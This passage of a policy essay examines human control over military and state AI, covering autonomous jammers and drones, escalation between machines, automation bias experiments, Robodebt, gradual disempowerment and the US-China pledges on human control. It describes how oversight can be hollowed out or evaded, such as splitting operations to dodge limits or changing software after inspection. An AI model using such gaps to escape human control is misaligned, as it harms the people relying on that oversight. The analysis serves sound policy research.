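The older Pentagon directive tried to stop designers from moving from weapons that track targets to weapons that select them. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost its link, it was not allowed to select and attack targets that no authorized operator had chosen. A jammed drone could finish its attack but not choose a new target. However, the directive still let developers seek approval for autonomous weapons.

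Fiber-optic control weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to delegate to AI, because the pilot can steer the drone through the cable until impact. Competition forced both armies to find a link that did not depend on radio or do without one. Russia chose to mass-produce fiber-optic drones because the cable worked, not because it objected to giving machines control.

Unlike software, the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and is too short for attacks hundreds of kilometers behind the front. Every drone also still needs a pilot. An army that wants to send out hundreds of drones at once, or strike a distant factory through heavy jamming, has a stronger reason to put the decision on board. Fiber has made autonomy less necessary in short-range attacks, but most of the pressure to adopt it elsewhere remains.

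The same pressure applies to jammers. Updating their libraries within three hours requires a fast connection between the front and the analysts at home, and an enemy will try to cut it. The more the enemy succeeds, the stronger the case for jammers that learn on board.

### When a small decision is not small

A brief, reversible signal can have serious consequences if it interferes with a sensor that also watches for nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service lists the Space Based Infrared System, the American satellites that detect missile launches, among the systems that ordinary military operations rely on. An enemy might jam the satellites' radio links to hide a conventional missile strike. American officers would then have to decide whether their nuclear warning had degraded because of a fault, a local operation or preparation for a nuclear attack.

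Even a tiny risk per decision becomes large when a machine makes enough decisions. Suppose each of the jammer's 36,000 loops an hour has a one-in-a-million chance of disrupting a nuclear warning radar, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disruption is about 3.5% in an hour and 97% in 100 hours. In practice, the errors would probably come in clusters, since the jammer could send thousands of signals at a single radar it had misidentified. But approving jammers because each transmission is trivial would miss this cumulative risk.

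Learning systems may be more likely than library-based ones to jam a warning radar. A library can list warning radars that the system must never jam, and a simple library-based system may ignore signals it does not recognize. A learning system is useful because it responds to unfamiliar signals, but one of them could come from a warning radar operating in an unrecorded mode. Forbidding jamming on certain frequencies and in certain areas would reduce the danger, but an enemy could then move its ordinary radars onto the protected frequencies.

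Two incidents show how states have reacted when their warning radars were disrupted or attacked, although neither involved automated jamming. On 23 May 1967 a solar storm disrupted American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. Officers suspected Soviet jamming, and the Air Force prepared aircraft for war. The aircraft stayed on the ground after solar forecasters explained the cause. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only some reassurance, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia therefore had little reason to think a nuclear attack would follow. The same strike by the United States would have alarmed Russia much more.

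Two automated jammers could in theory start or widen a conflict by reacting to each other, but no such case has been publicly documented. A similar process has happened in commerce. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other for at least ten days and drove the price of a biology book about flies above $23 million. One program always set its price about 27% above the other seller's, and the other always undercut the first by a fraction of a percent.

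Jammers would be faster. If two jammers each responded to the other by transmitting 10% more strongly, and each response took a tenth of a second, their power would rise more than a hundredfold in five seconds. Transmitters have a maximum power, so this increase would soon stop. The exchange would become dangerous if the rules allowed a different kind of response, such as firing a missile that homes in on the jammer. A reversible action by one machine could then cause a lethal action by another before either crew understood what had started it.

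Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that military AI in general could misread incomplete data and recommend a disproportionate response, while leaving people less time to deliberate. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, Qi (2026) proposes a channel through which China and the United States could quickly check whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". They would exchange details such as when it happened, what it affected and any signs of deception, and leave blame for later.

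Such a channel could have helped in 1967, when officers had time to ask what was wrong with the radars, but it would be too slow to interrupt an exchange that lasts five seconds. Each side would have to set limits in advance, such as a rule that no system may fire a missile in response to jamming until a person approves.

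## Going to war and running the state: who decides when machines prepare the choice

Resort to force, a state's decision to begin a war or a major military operation, has much more in common with nuclear launch than radar jamming does. It is similarly rare and grave, whereas a jammer can make more decisions in a minute than most governments make about war in a century. Resort to force often allows more time than nuclear launch. The United States and its allies, for example, argued in public for months before invading Iraq in 2003. Because it is not nuclear, it offers a test of whether restraint depends on the nuclear taboo.

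As far as outsiders know, every government still leaves the decision to go to war to people. That is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because until recently no machine was fit even to advise a leader on going to war. Leaders also have a motive for keeping the decision that the four proposed causes leave out. Deciding on war is among the greatest powers of their office, and few politicians give up such a power willingly. The same motive may explain part of the restraint on nuclear launch, although American presidents did share that power with their commanders in case a president died before he could use it.

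### Two routes into the decision

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a research project on how AI could enter decisions to go to war, and describes two routes. The first is automated self-defense, in which a machine's response to an apparent attack starts a war. In a scenario taken from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, an autonomous underwater vehicle misinterprets a warning shot, and the encounter escalates. This could happen if a government delegated only a smaller decision, such as when a vessel may defend itself, and sent the vessel somewhere tense, without ever choosing to delegate the decision to go to war.

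The second route is decision support. Contractors have already tested tools for predicting Taliban attacks, and intelligence agencies use AI to collect and analyze information. Erskine and Miller call more direct use in war decisions "imminent and inevitable" because AI has spread through many other fields, states want to match their rivals, and AI companies now sell to armed forces. They concede that this forecast is speculative. The spread of AI in medicine is weak evidence that a cabinet will ask a machine about war, and a leader can decline to ask. It is harder to decline intelligence that analysts have already prepared with AI, so AI will probably influence war decisions that way first.

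### Prediction and judgment

On the ChinaTalk podcast, Vaddi says he considers nuclear use a political decision. He imagines an adviser telling the president that the enemy will have to surrender if the plan destroys its targets. The president must also consider whether the people of the other country will fight on, and how voters and foreign governments will react. Schneider, the host, applies the point to a conventional strike on Iran. A computer might predict with 97% certainty that a bomb would kill the Supreme Leader, but with little certainty who would replace him or whether unrest would follow.

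Better machines might improve those forecasts, but somebody would still have to decide which outcome was worth a war. In their Brookings essay, *Artificial intelligence in war*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, which uses available data to estimate what is unknown, from judgment, which determines which outcomes matter and how much. They accept that machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful. Military problems are rarely like that, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to increase the need for people who can choose what to predict and what to do about it.

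The earlier model of a nuclear warning contains both. A machine could estimate the chance that an alarm is real, but data alone cannot determine how much worse an accidental war would be than a late response, because that depends on what a country values. A machine might also estimate a 30% chance that a neighbor will invade, and a government would still have to judge whether that justified attacking first.

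Machines are also likely to be bad at the prediction itself. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, point out that each war involves many decisions about using force but only one to begin the war, so developers have few past cases of that decision to train on. Each case also tends to involve a new enemy. Wars provide plenty of feedback about weapons, but nobody can establish afterwards whether the decision to start one was right. If a government attacks first because a machine predicted an invasion, the invasion may never come, whether or not the prediction was correct.

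### The people between the developers and the leader

Judgment can pass from a leader to other people before anyone switches the system on. Müller and colleagues distinguish three groups: the developers who build the system; the politicians, commanders and advisers who use it; and the integrators who fit it into government. The integrators are project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface specialists. They explain the leaders' needs to the developers and the machine's limits to the leaders. An integrator may decide whether the screen shows uncertainty as a range of numbers, as a color or not at all.

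Integrators can hardly test such choices the way a company tries two versions of a screen on thousands of customers, because a system for war decisions has only a handful of users. These users change with elections, and they can overrule or dismiss the integrator. Users may also resist complexity they need. In a 2003 American project on military planning software, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer method the tool offered.

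Müller and colleagues use a 2025 incident to show what can happen without integrators. Senior American officials discussed strikes on Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number. This happened even though the app's encryption worked perfectly. Such analogies are the best evidence available, since no publicly known system yet advises a leader on whether to go to war.

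### Keeping the signature and losing the decision

A prime minister in a border crisis might use software that reads 10,000 intelligence reports and shows her 20. It drafts three options (a diplomatic protest, an air strike and full mobilization) and predicts that the strike will work only if launched within six hours. She chooses the strike and signs the order. One of the reports she didn't see suggested that the enemy's troop movements were an exercise. None of the options was to telephone the other government, and she had too little time to discover what was missing. She had formal control, but the software had determined which facts and options she saw and how long she thought she had to decide.

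*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for haste. Time may be inherently short, as when missiles are in flight, or an organization may create the shortage by making people keep up with the machine. One source in the reporting on Israel's targeting operations said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Even when time is inherently short, speed may not help, because checking a doubtful output can use up the time the machine saved.

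Fear of blame also makes people defer to the machine. An official who wrongly overrides it has to answer for the mistake personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. A prime minister who ignored a correct warning of an attack would also be held personally responsible.

Direct human control is not always better. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that putting a person in the loop creates "a false sense of security". When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the US Navy tells the pilot to keep both hands off the control stick because the computer flies that part more safely. The Navy has launched aircraft thousands of times and knows what a good launch looks like, so it can trust the computer, but no government has comparable experience of starting wars.

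An organization that makes many decisions can test whether its reviewers have real control. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could plant bad recommendations and count how many its staff approve. But a head of government may make only one decision about war in her career, and no adviser would dare to test her with a false report of an invasion. Because such decisions are rare, leaving them to a person takes little effort, but it is hard to detect when that person has lost real control.

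### How readily people follow a machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) tested for automation bias in 9,000 adults from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, after participants gave an answer, an AI or a human analyst suggested one that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

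When the suggestion came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so these figures measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them. The lower figure for people with the most background also rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

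In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The table shows the practice scores and the results from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

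| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong AI answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds in which the AI was right and they did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. But the public's practice scores were close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they had barely learned the task, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues read the last row as showing that people widely rejected good advice. The row probably overstates how often this happened, because the number of rounds analyzed is about what we would expect if the analysis included participants whose first answer already agreed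 with the AI.

In experiments in Israel, people were more reluctant to follow advice from AI than from humans. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of an AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong distrust of the AI, especially when a strike would do heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but the gap disappeared when they received more detail. The comparison cannot show whether participants approved too many strikes on either kind of advice. They also were not working for superiors who rewarded speed.

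Only one of these studies concerned strategic decisions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. The officers were judging hypothetical systems and might behave differently when given a real recommendation.

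The evidence does not show that people simply approve whatever a machine recommends. Training and information that people can check both help. But participants in the aircraft tests could look at the aircraft themselves, whereas a leader may learn about a crisis only through the machine.

#### Human advisers mislead too

Leaders have always relied on other people to select the facts they see. In August 1964 President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam after reports of a second attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. That attack almost certainly never happened. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A machine might have done better because it has no career to protect, and we should compare it with advisers like these instead of with ideal ones.

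But a leader can ask an adviser what he left out and then consult a rival. In 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. President Bush went to war anyway, so dissent doesn't always change a decision, but it was available to anyone who wanted it. Erskine and Miller expect the 18 organizations in the American intelligence community to develop their own AI systems and perhaps give the president conflicting advice. They see this as a complication, but conflicting advice would at least reveal uncertainty. If all 18 relied on the same company's model, the president might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

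### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Welfare and tax offices make millions of decisions, most of them small and quick. They have plenty of data and written rules, so they seem to meet Goldfarb and Lindsay's conditions for replacing people with machines. Two scandals that began long before today's AI agents show how automating such decisions can go wrong.

In 2015 Australia began automating its search for overpaid welfare, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the average with what people had reported. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. She would have earned A$2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing while claiming, but the software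 would average this to A$1,000 for every fortnight and treat her as having hidden that amount each fortnight she was on benefits. She would then have to prove it wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before.

Staff had previously checked such mismatches themselves and pursued about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started that many in a week. In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

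The government was slow to correct the fault, even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. A tribunal member ruled against it in 2017. The government did not appeal, so the rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases, and the system kept running. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, and announced refunds in 2020. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

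The Dutch scandal involved more human review. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit applications to inspect. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not being a Dutch citizen raised the score, and that officials who inspected high-scoring applications did not learn the reasons for the score. Officials could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small error, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

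The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, two years after the national ombudsman criticized the tax authority's treatment of parents. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, when about 26,000 parents were thought to be affected. The state has since recognized more than 30,000 affected parents and was still paying compensation in 2025.

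Neither system was advanced. Robodebt relied on simple division, and the Dutch model produced a risk score. Ministers, officials and judges caused much of the harm, but automation let bad policies reach many more people before anyone stopped them.

### What governments hand to AI now

Newer systems can read documents and write text, and AI agents can also use other software to carry out a task in several steps. In early 2025, staff of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, used a language model to identify expendable contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica found that the model marked more than 2,000 contracts after reading only the first few pages of each, and that it greatly overstated the value of some. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before canceling any.

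In January 2026, Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help assess whether certain treatments are necessary. A clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the companies earn a share of the money saved when Medicare does not pay for care it considers unnecessary. The clinician's employer therefore has a financial reason to prefer refusals.

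Other governments have given AI broader roles. In September 2025 Albania appointed a virtual minister, Diella, to oversee public procurement, although the president's decree made the prime minister responsible for Diella. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an agent to guide job seekers through public services. The same month ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. An error in a regulation could affect far more people than an error in one person's file.

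Officials formally make the final decision in most of these cases. AI reads, sorts and drafts, and in doing so it could shape a prime minister's choice about war.

### Cost, volume and who pays for errors

Civil government has reasons to delegate that have little to do with foreign rivals, such as lower staffing costs. An agency that handles a million claims a year and spends half an hour on each needs 500,000 hours of work, or about 300 full-time staff. If software cut the time per claim to three minutes, 30 people could do the work.

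Most of the harm from the agency's mistakes also falls on other people. If the software wrongly refuses 1% of the claims, 10,000 people lose money, and the agency appears to save money until they win their appeals. Armies have better reasons to correct a machine that shoots down their own aircraft. Robodebt's errors looked like recovered money, so the scheme seemed to perform better the more people it wrongly charged. Those people could not switch to another welfare agency.

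This makes restraint easier in one respect. Australia ended Robodebt without needing another country's agreement and without becoming less secure. Competitive pressure might make an army afraid to be the only one to slow down, but a welfare office mainly needs more money to do so.

### Many small delegations

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without an AI rebellion or any single disastrous decision. They reason that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can protest, refuse orders or expose abuses. If AI does their work, the government can ignore them more easily. Companies that need fewer workers may also use their wealth to influence the law in ways that weaken people further. Each office or company may have good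 reasons for its own part in this process.

Small steps toward automation add up. If a ministry automated 5% of its staff's remaining decisions each year, the staff would be making 36% of the original number after 20 years. By then, many of the people who knew how to do the work would have left, so taking the decisions back would be difficult.

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal only partly support this argument, because people regained control. Judges, journalists and politicians could intervene because they did not depend on the systems they were criticizing. Intervening might become harder if they used similar AI for their own work. But AI could also strengthen citizens. A capable assistant could have shown a Robodebt victim in minutes how the software had averaged her income, and helped her write an appeal. The most extreme outcome requires AI to replace people in nearly every important role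 while those who still have power fail to stop it. Nothing so far shows that this will happen, although the incentives in civil government push in that direction.

Laws requiring human review are the obvious defense. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, so an official's glance at the file might seem enough to avoid the restriction. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to recognize automation bias. Britain loosened its rules in 2025 to allow fully automated decisions in more cases, as long as people could contest them and ask for a human to step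 in.

Such laws often require too much of reviewers. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight required. Even a careful review protects only the person whose case is reviewed. It would not reveal that the software had chosen which files to open, or that officials who used to reject 20% of recommendations now rejected 1%.

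Detecting that kind of change requires rules for the whole system. An agency could publish how often its staff and the courts overturn the machine's decisions, plant test cases, and keep enough trained people to run the service without it. It could also suspend the system automatically when too many appeals succeed, a rule that might have stopped Robodebt in 2017.

The nuclear pledge is a reasonable model for decisions about war. A government could promise that a named leader will decide whether to start one, and keeping that promise would require few people because such decisions are rare. To protect more than the leader's formal approval, the promise would also have to cover how machines inform the leader, as the Western pledge of 2022 does for nuclear weapons.

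The same model, which reserves grave decisions for a head of government, would not have helped the people caught up in Robodebt. No leader can personally consider 433,000 debts averaging A$4,100, and no single debt would have seemed grave enough to reserve. The decision that affected them all was to adopt the scheme, which ministers themselves approved as a budget measure in 2015.

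## Attempts to extend the nuclear pledge to other military AI

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries had agreed on limits to the military use of "SI", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

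The broadest of these wordings covers every decision, while the narrowest covers only the start of a large operation.

| Action | If humans must be involved in any military decision | If humans must be involved in launching a major operation |
|---|---|---|
| A jammer picks a countermeasure | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A ship's gun fires by itself at a missile | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Software chooses 1,000 targets in a campaign that a president ordered | Forbidden | Allowed |
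| An uncrewed vessel returns fire by itself | Forbidden | Depends on what counts as major |
| A computer begins an air campaign | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Neither government can have meant the broad version literally. American and Chinese warships both carry guns that can automatically fire at incoming missiles, and jammers work too fast for a person to keep up. The narrow version would require almost nothing new, since, as far as outsiders know, people in every country already make the decision to go to war.

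Cases between these extremes depend on the meaning of "major", which neither side has defined. A government could judge an operation by the number of weapons, the expected deaths or the importance of the target. One drone attacking one radar is a minor operation by the number of weapons, but a major one by the importance of the target if the radar warns of nuclear attack. A limit based on numbers would also be easy to avoid. If an operation became major at 100 targets, a commander could order ten operations with 90 targets each and leave all 900 strikes to a machine. "Involved" is just as vague, because an officer who switches a system on in the morning is involved in whatever it attacks that afternoon.

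Biden and Xi's statement of November 2024 was narrower but firmer. It applied only to nuclear use, and both governments put it in writing, as The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Nuclear weapons are easy to recognize, so the statement needed no qualifier like "major". For other military AI, the White House statement called only for "prudent and responsible" development.

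No written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contains the promise that Bessent described. According to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control" but did not mention its military use. Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, which includes a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

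Xi may well have agreed at the meeting, but anyone who later accused either country of breaking the promise could quote only an American minister's description of it.

The two governments had taken a more practical step in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Either side can use such a channel whenever something alarms it, so the channel doesn't depend on a definition of "major".

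### Votes, treaty talks and summits

Other governments have tried to get the large military powers to accept written limits. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Mexico's non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both have promised human control in their own statements.

The United States has moved toward Russia's position on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions. Breaking Defense reported that the United States voted in favor, Russia voted against and China abstained. The Assembly passed another resolution on them in December 2025, by 164 votes to six, and this time the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

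Supporters of a binding treaty have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols restricting particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Halfway through their review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Consensus is hard to reach even without determined opponents. If each of 100 states had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all 100 would accept it only 37% of the time.

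*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over five days in Geneva. At the start of the week, a clear majority favored negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night, the supporters gave up the word "protocol" and settled for "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, a draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone by half past three. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force open.

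Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for the weak result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes it to opposition from both countries. But Løvold says that only Russia held out at the end, so we don't know whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft.

Supporters could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join.

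The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have produced non-binding texts, and support for them from the great powers has declined. The United States and China both endorsed the text of the 2023 meeting in The Hague, to which the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024 but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did.

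Two months after China refused to endorse the text in Seoul, Xi accepted the principle of human control over nuclear weapons with Biden, so the refusal was not a rejection of that principle. Xi may have been more willing to make the promise to an equal than to endorse a text drafted by American allies.

### What American and Chinese policy allows

American policy does not require a human in the loop for conventional weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the target and the situation. An officer who approves an area, a period and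 a type of target may therefore meet the standard without seeing any individual target.

The directive's main safeguard is two rounds of review by senior officials, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive when there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons, such as air defenses, are exempt from this review if they protect crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These weapons may select equipment as targets but not people.

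The 2023 version extended this exemption to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Navies originally accepted automatic fire because a slow response could get the crew killed, but an uncrewed vessel has no crew to protect. The extension also comes close to the scenario in which an autonomous vessel misreads a warning shot and starts a wider conflict. The supervising operator is the main protection against that, and jamming could cut the operator off from the vessel.

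A defense secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, although the law requires the Pentagon to report changes to Congress within 30 days. The rule on nuclear use is harder to remove because it is in a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and it names three: the way weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. But the section states a policy without setting a penalty, and it does not cover conventional weapons or the software that advises a president.

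China has called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems" and supported the idea of a ban on autonomous weapons. However, according to Breaking Defense, it tends to define an autonomous weapon as one that has no human oversight and that nobody can shut off once it is in use. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets would fall outside this definition if its operator could recall it, as would an automatic naval gun with an off switch. Armies already have their own reasons to avoid weapons they cannot stop, so such a ban would restrict China very little.

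The two governments' positions are therefore closer than they sound. The United States openly reserves the right to build autonomous weapons and reviews them internally, while China supports banning a type that hardly any commander would want.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

When a government will not accept limits by treaty, a company whose AI it uses can try to impose them by contract. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, when the Pentagon was already using its model Claude on classified networks. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Officials said they did not want to do either of the things Anthropic feared, but that a contractor should not restrict lawful military operations.

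In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons on the grounds that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. He accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, so he was asking the Pentagon only to delay using them.

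Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defense work. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review.

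The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the government made under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

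The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not a supplier's board, and a commander needs to know that software will not stop working during an operation because its maker objects. But a company may know better than its customer where its product fails, and sellers of many goods refuse to supply them for uses they consider unsafe.

One supplier could withhold its model but could not stop the Pentagon from buying another company's. Suppose five companies could each supply a good enough model, and each had an independent 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all five would refuse is only 17%. Even a limit that the Pentagon accepted might not cover many important uses. For example, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the use of Claude to suggest and rank targets in Iran, as long as people approved the strikes.

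### Why the nuclear pledge was easier to make

The nuclear pledge did not require Biden or Xi to give up anything either wanted. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said after their meeting that neither country had been about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control of nuclear use "a good place to start" for two leading AI powers.

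The pledge also covers far fewer weapons and people than a similar rule for drones would. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and a handful of leaders decide on their use. Ukraine alone bought around two million drones in 2024, and a rule on who may approve a drone strike would have to cover every unit that flies them and every workshop that updates their software.

A simple model of cheating shows why this difference matters. Suppose breaking a promise gives a state a military advantage A. With probability d, its rivals find out and stop restraining themselves too, causing the cheating state a loss L. Keeping the promise is then the better choice if A < d × L.

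Most governments see little or no advantage in automating nuclear launch, and may even see a disadvantage, so a promise to keep humans in control can hold even if nobody can detect a breach. But a state that secretly dropped human approval for its drones might win more battles. If that advantage were a tenth as large as the harm from losing its rivals' restraint, the promise would hold only if the chance of detection were above 10%. If the advantage were larger than the harm, even certain detection would not be enough.

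### What inspectors can and cannot see

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A country that wanted to hide 100 missiles would still need factories, transporters and crews that satellites might detect.

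A drone that waits for human approval can be physically identical to one that does not, because the difference may be a single software setting. An engineer could change that setting after the inspectors left and copy the change to a thousand drones overnight. States are also unwilling to show each other the code, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognizes tanks would know how to disguise them.

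Some indirect checks are possible. A drone with no radio or cable cannot receive an operator's approval during flight, so inspectors who found neither could prove that the drone lacks a human in the loop. Finding a radio would not prove that a human is in the loop, because operators may not use it. In a war, an enemy can see whether drones keep choosing new targets after jamming cuts their links.

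Staff size is another clue to how much review each target gets. If a targeting cell of 20 people working eight-hour days approved 1,000 targets a day, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time, even if the staff did nothing else. A government that claimed half an hour of review per target would have to show that it had more reviewers.

States could also keep sealed records. Each day a military would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its attack log, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. If a dispute arose, it could reveal the log, and the fingerprint would not match if the log had been changed. The military therefore couldn't rewrite its records after a mistake without being detected, but a machine could still log an approval that no officer gave.

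Nobody verifies the nuclear pledge in any of these ways. The 2024 statement doesn't provide for inspections or data exchange, and no outsider can check what software processes Russian radar warnings before they reach Putin. If any country has broken its pledge, others might learn of it only after an accident, if at all.

### The case for extending the pledge

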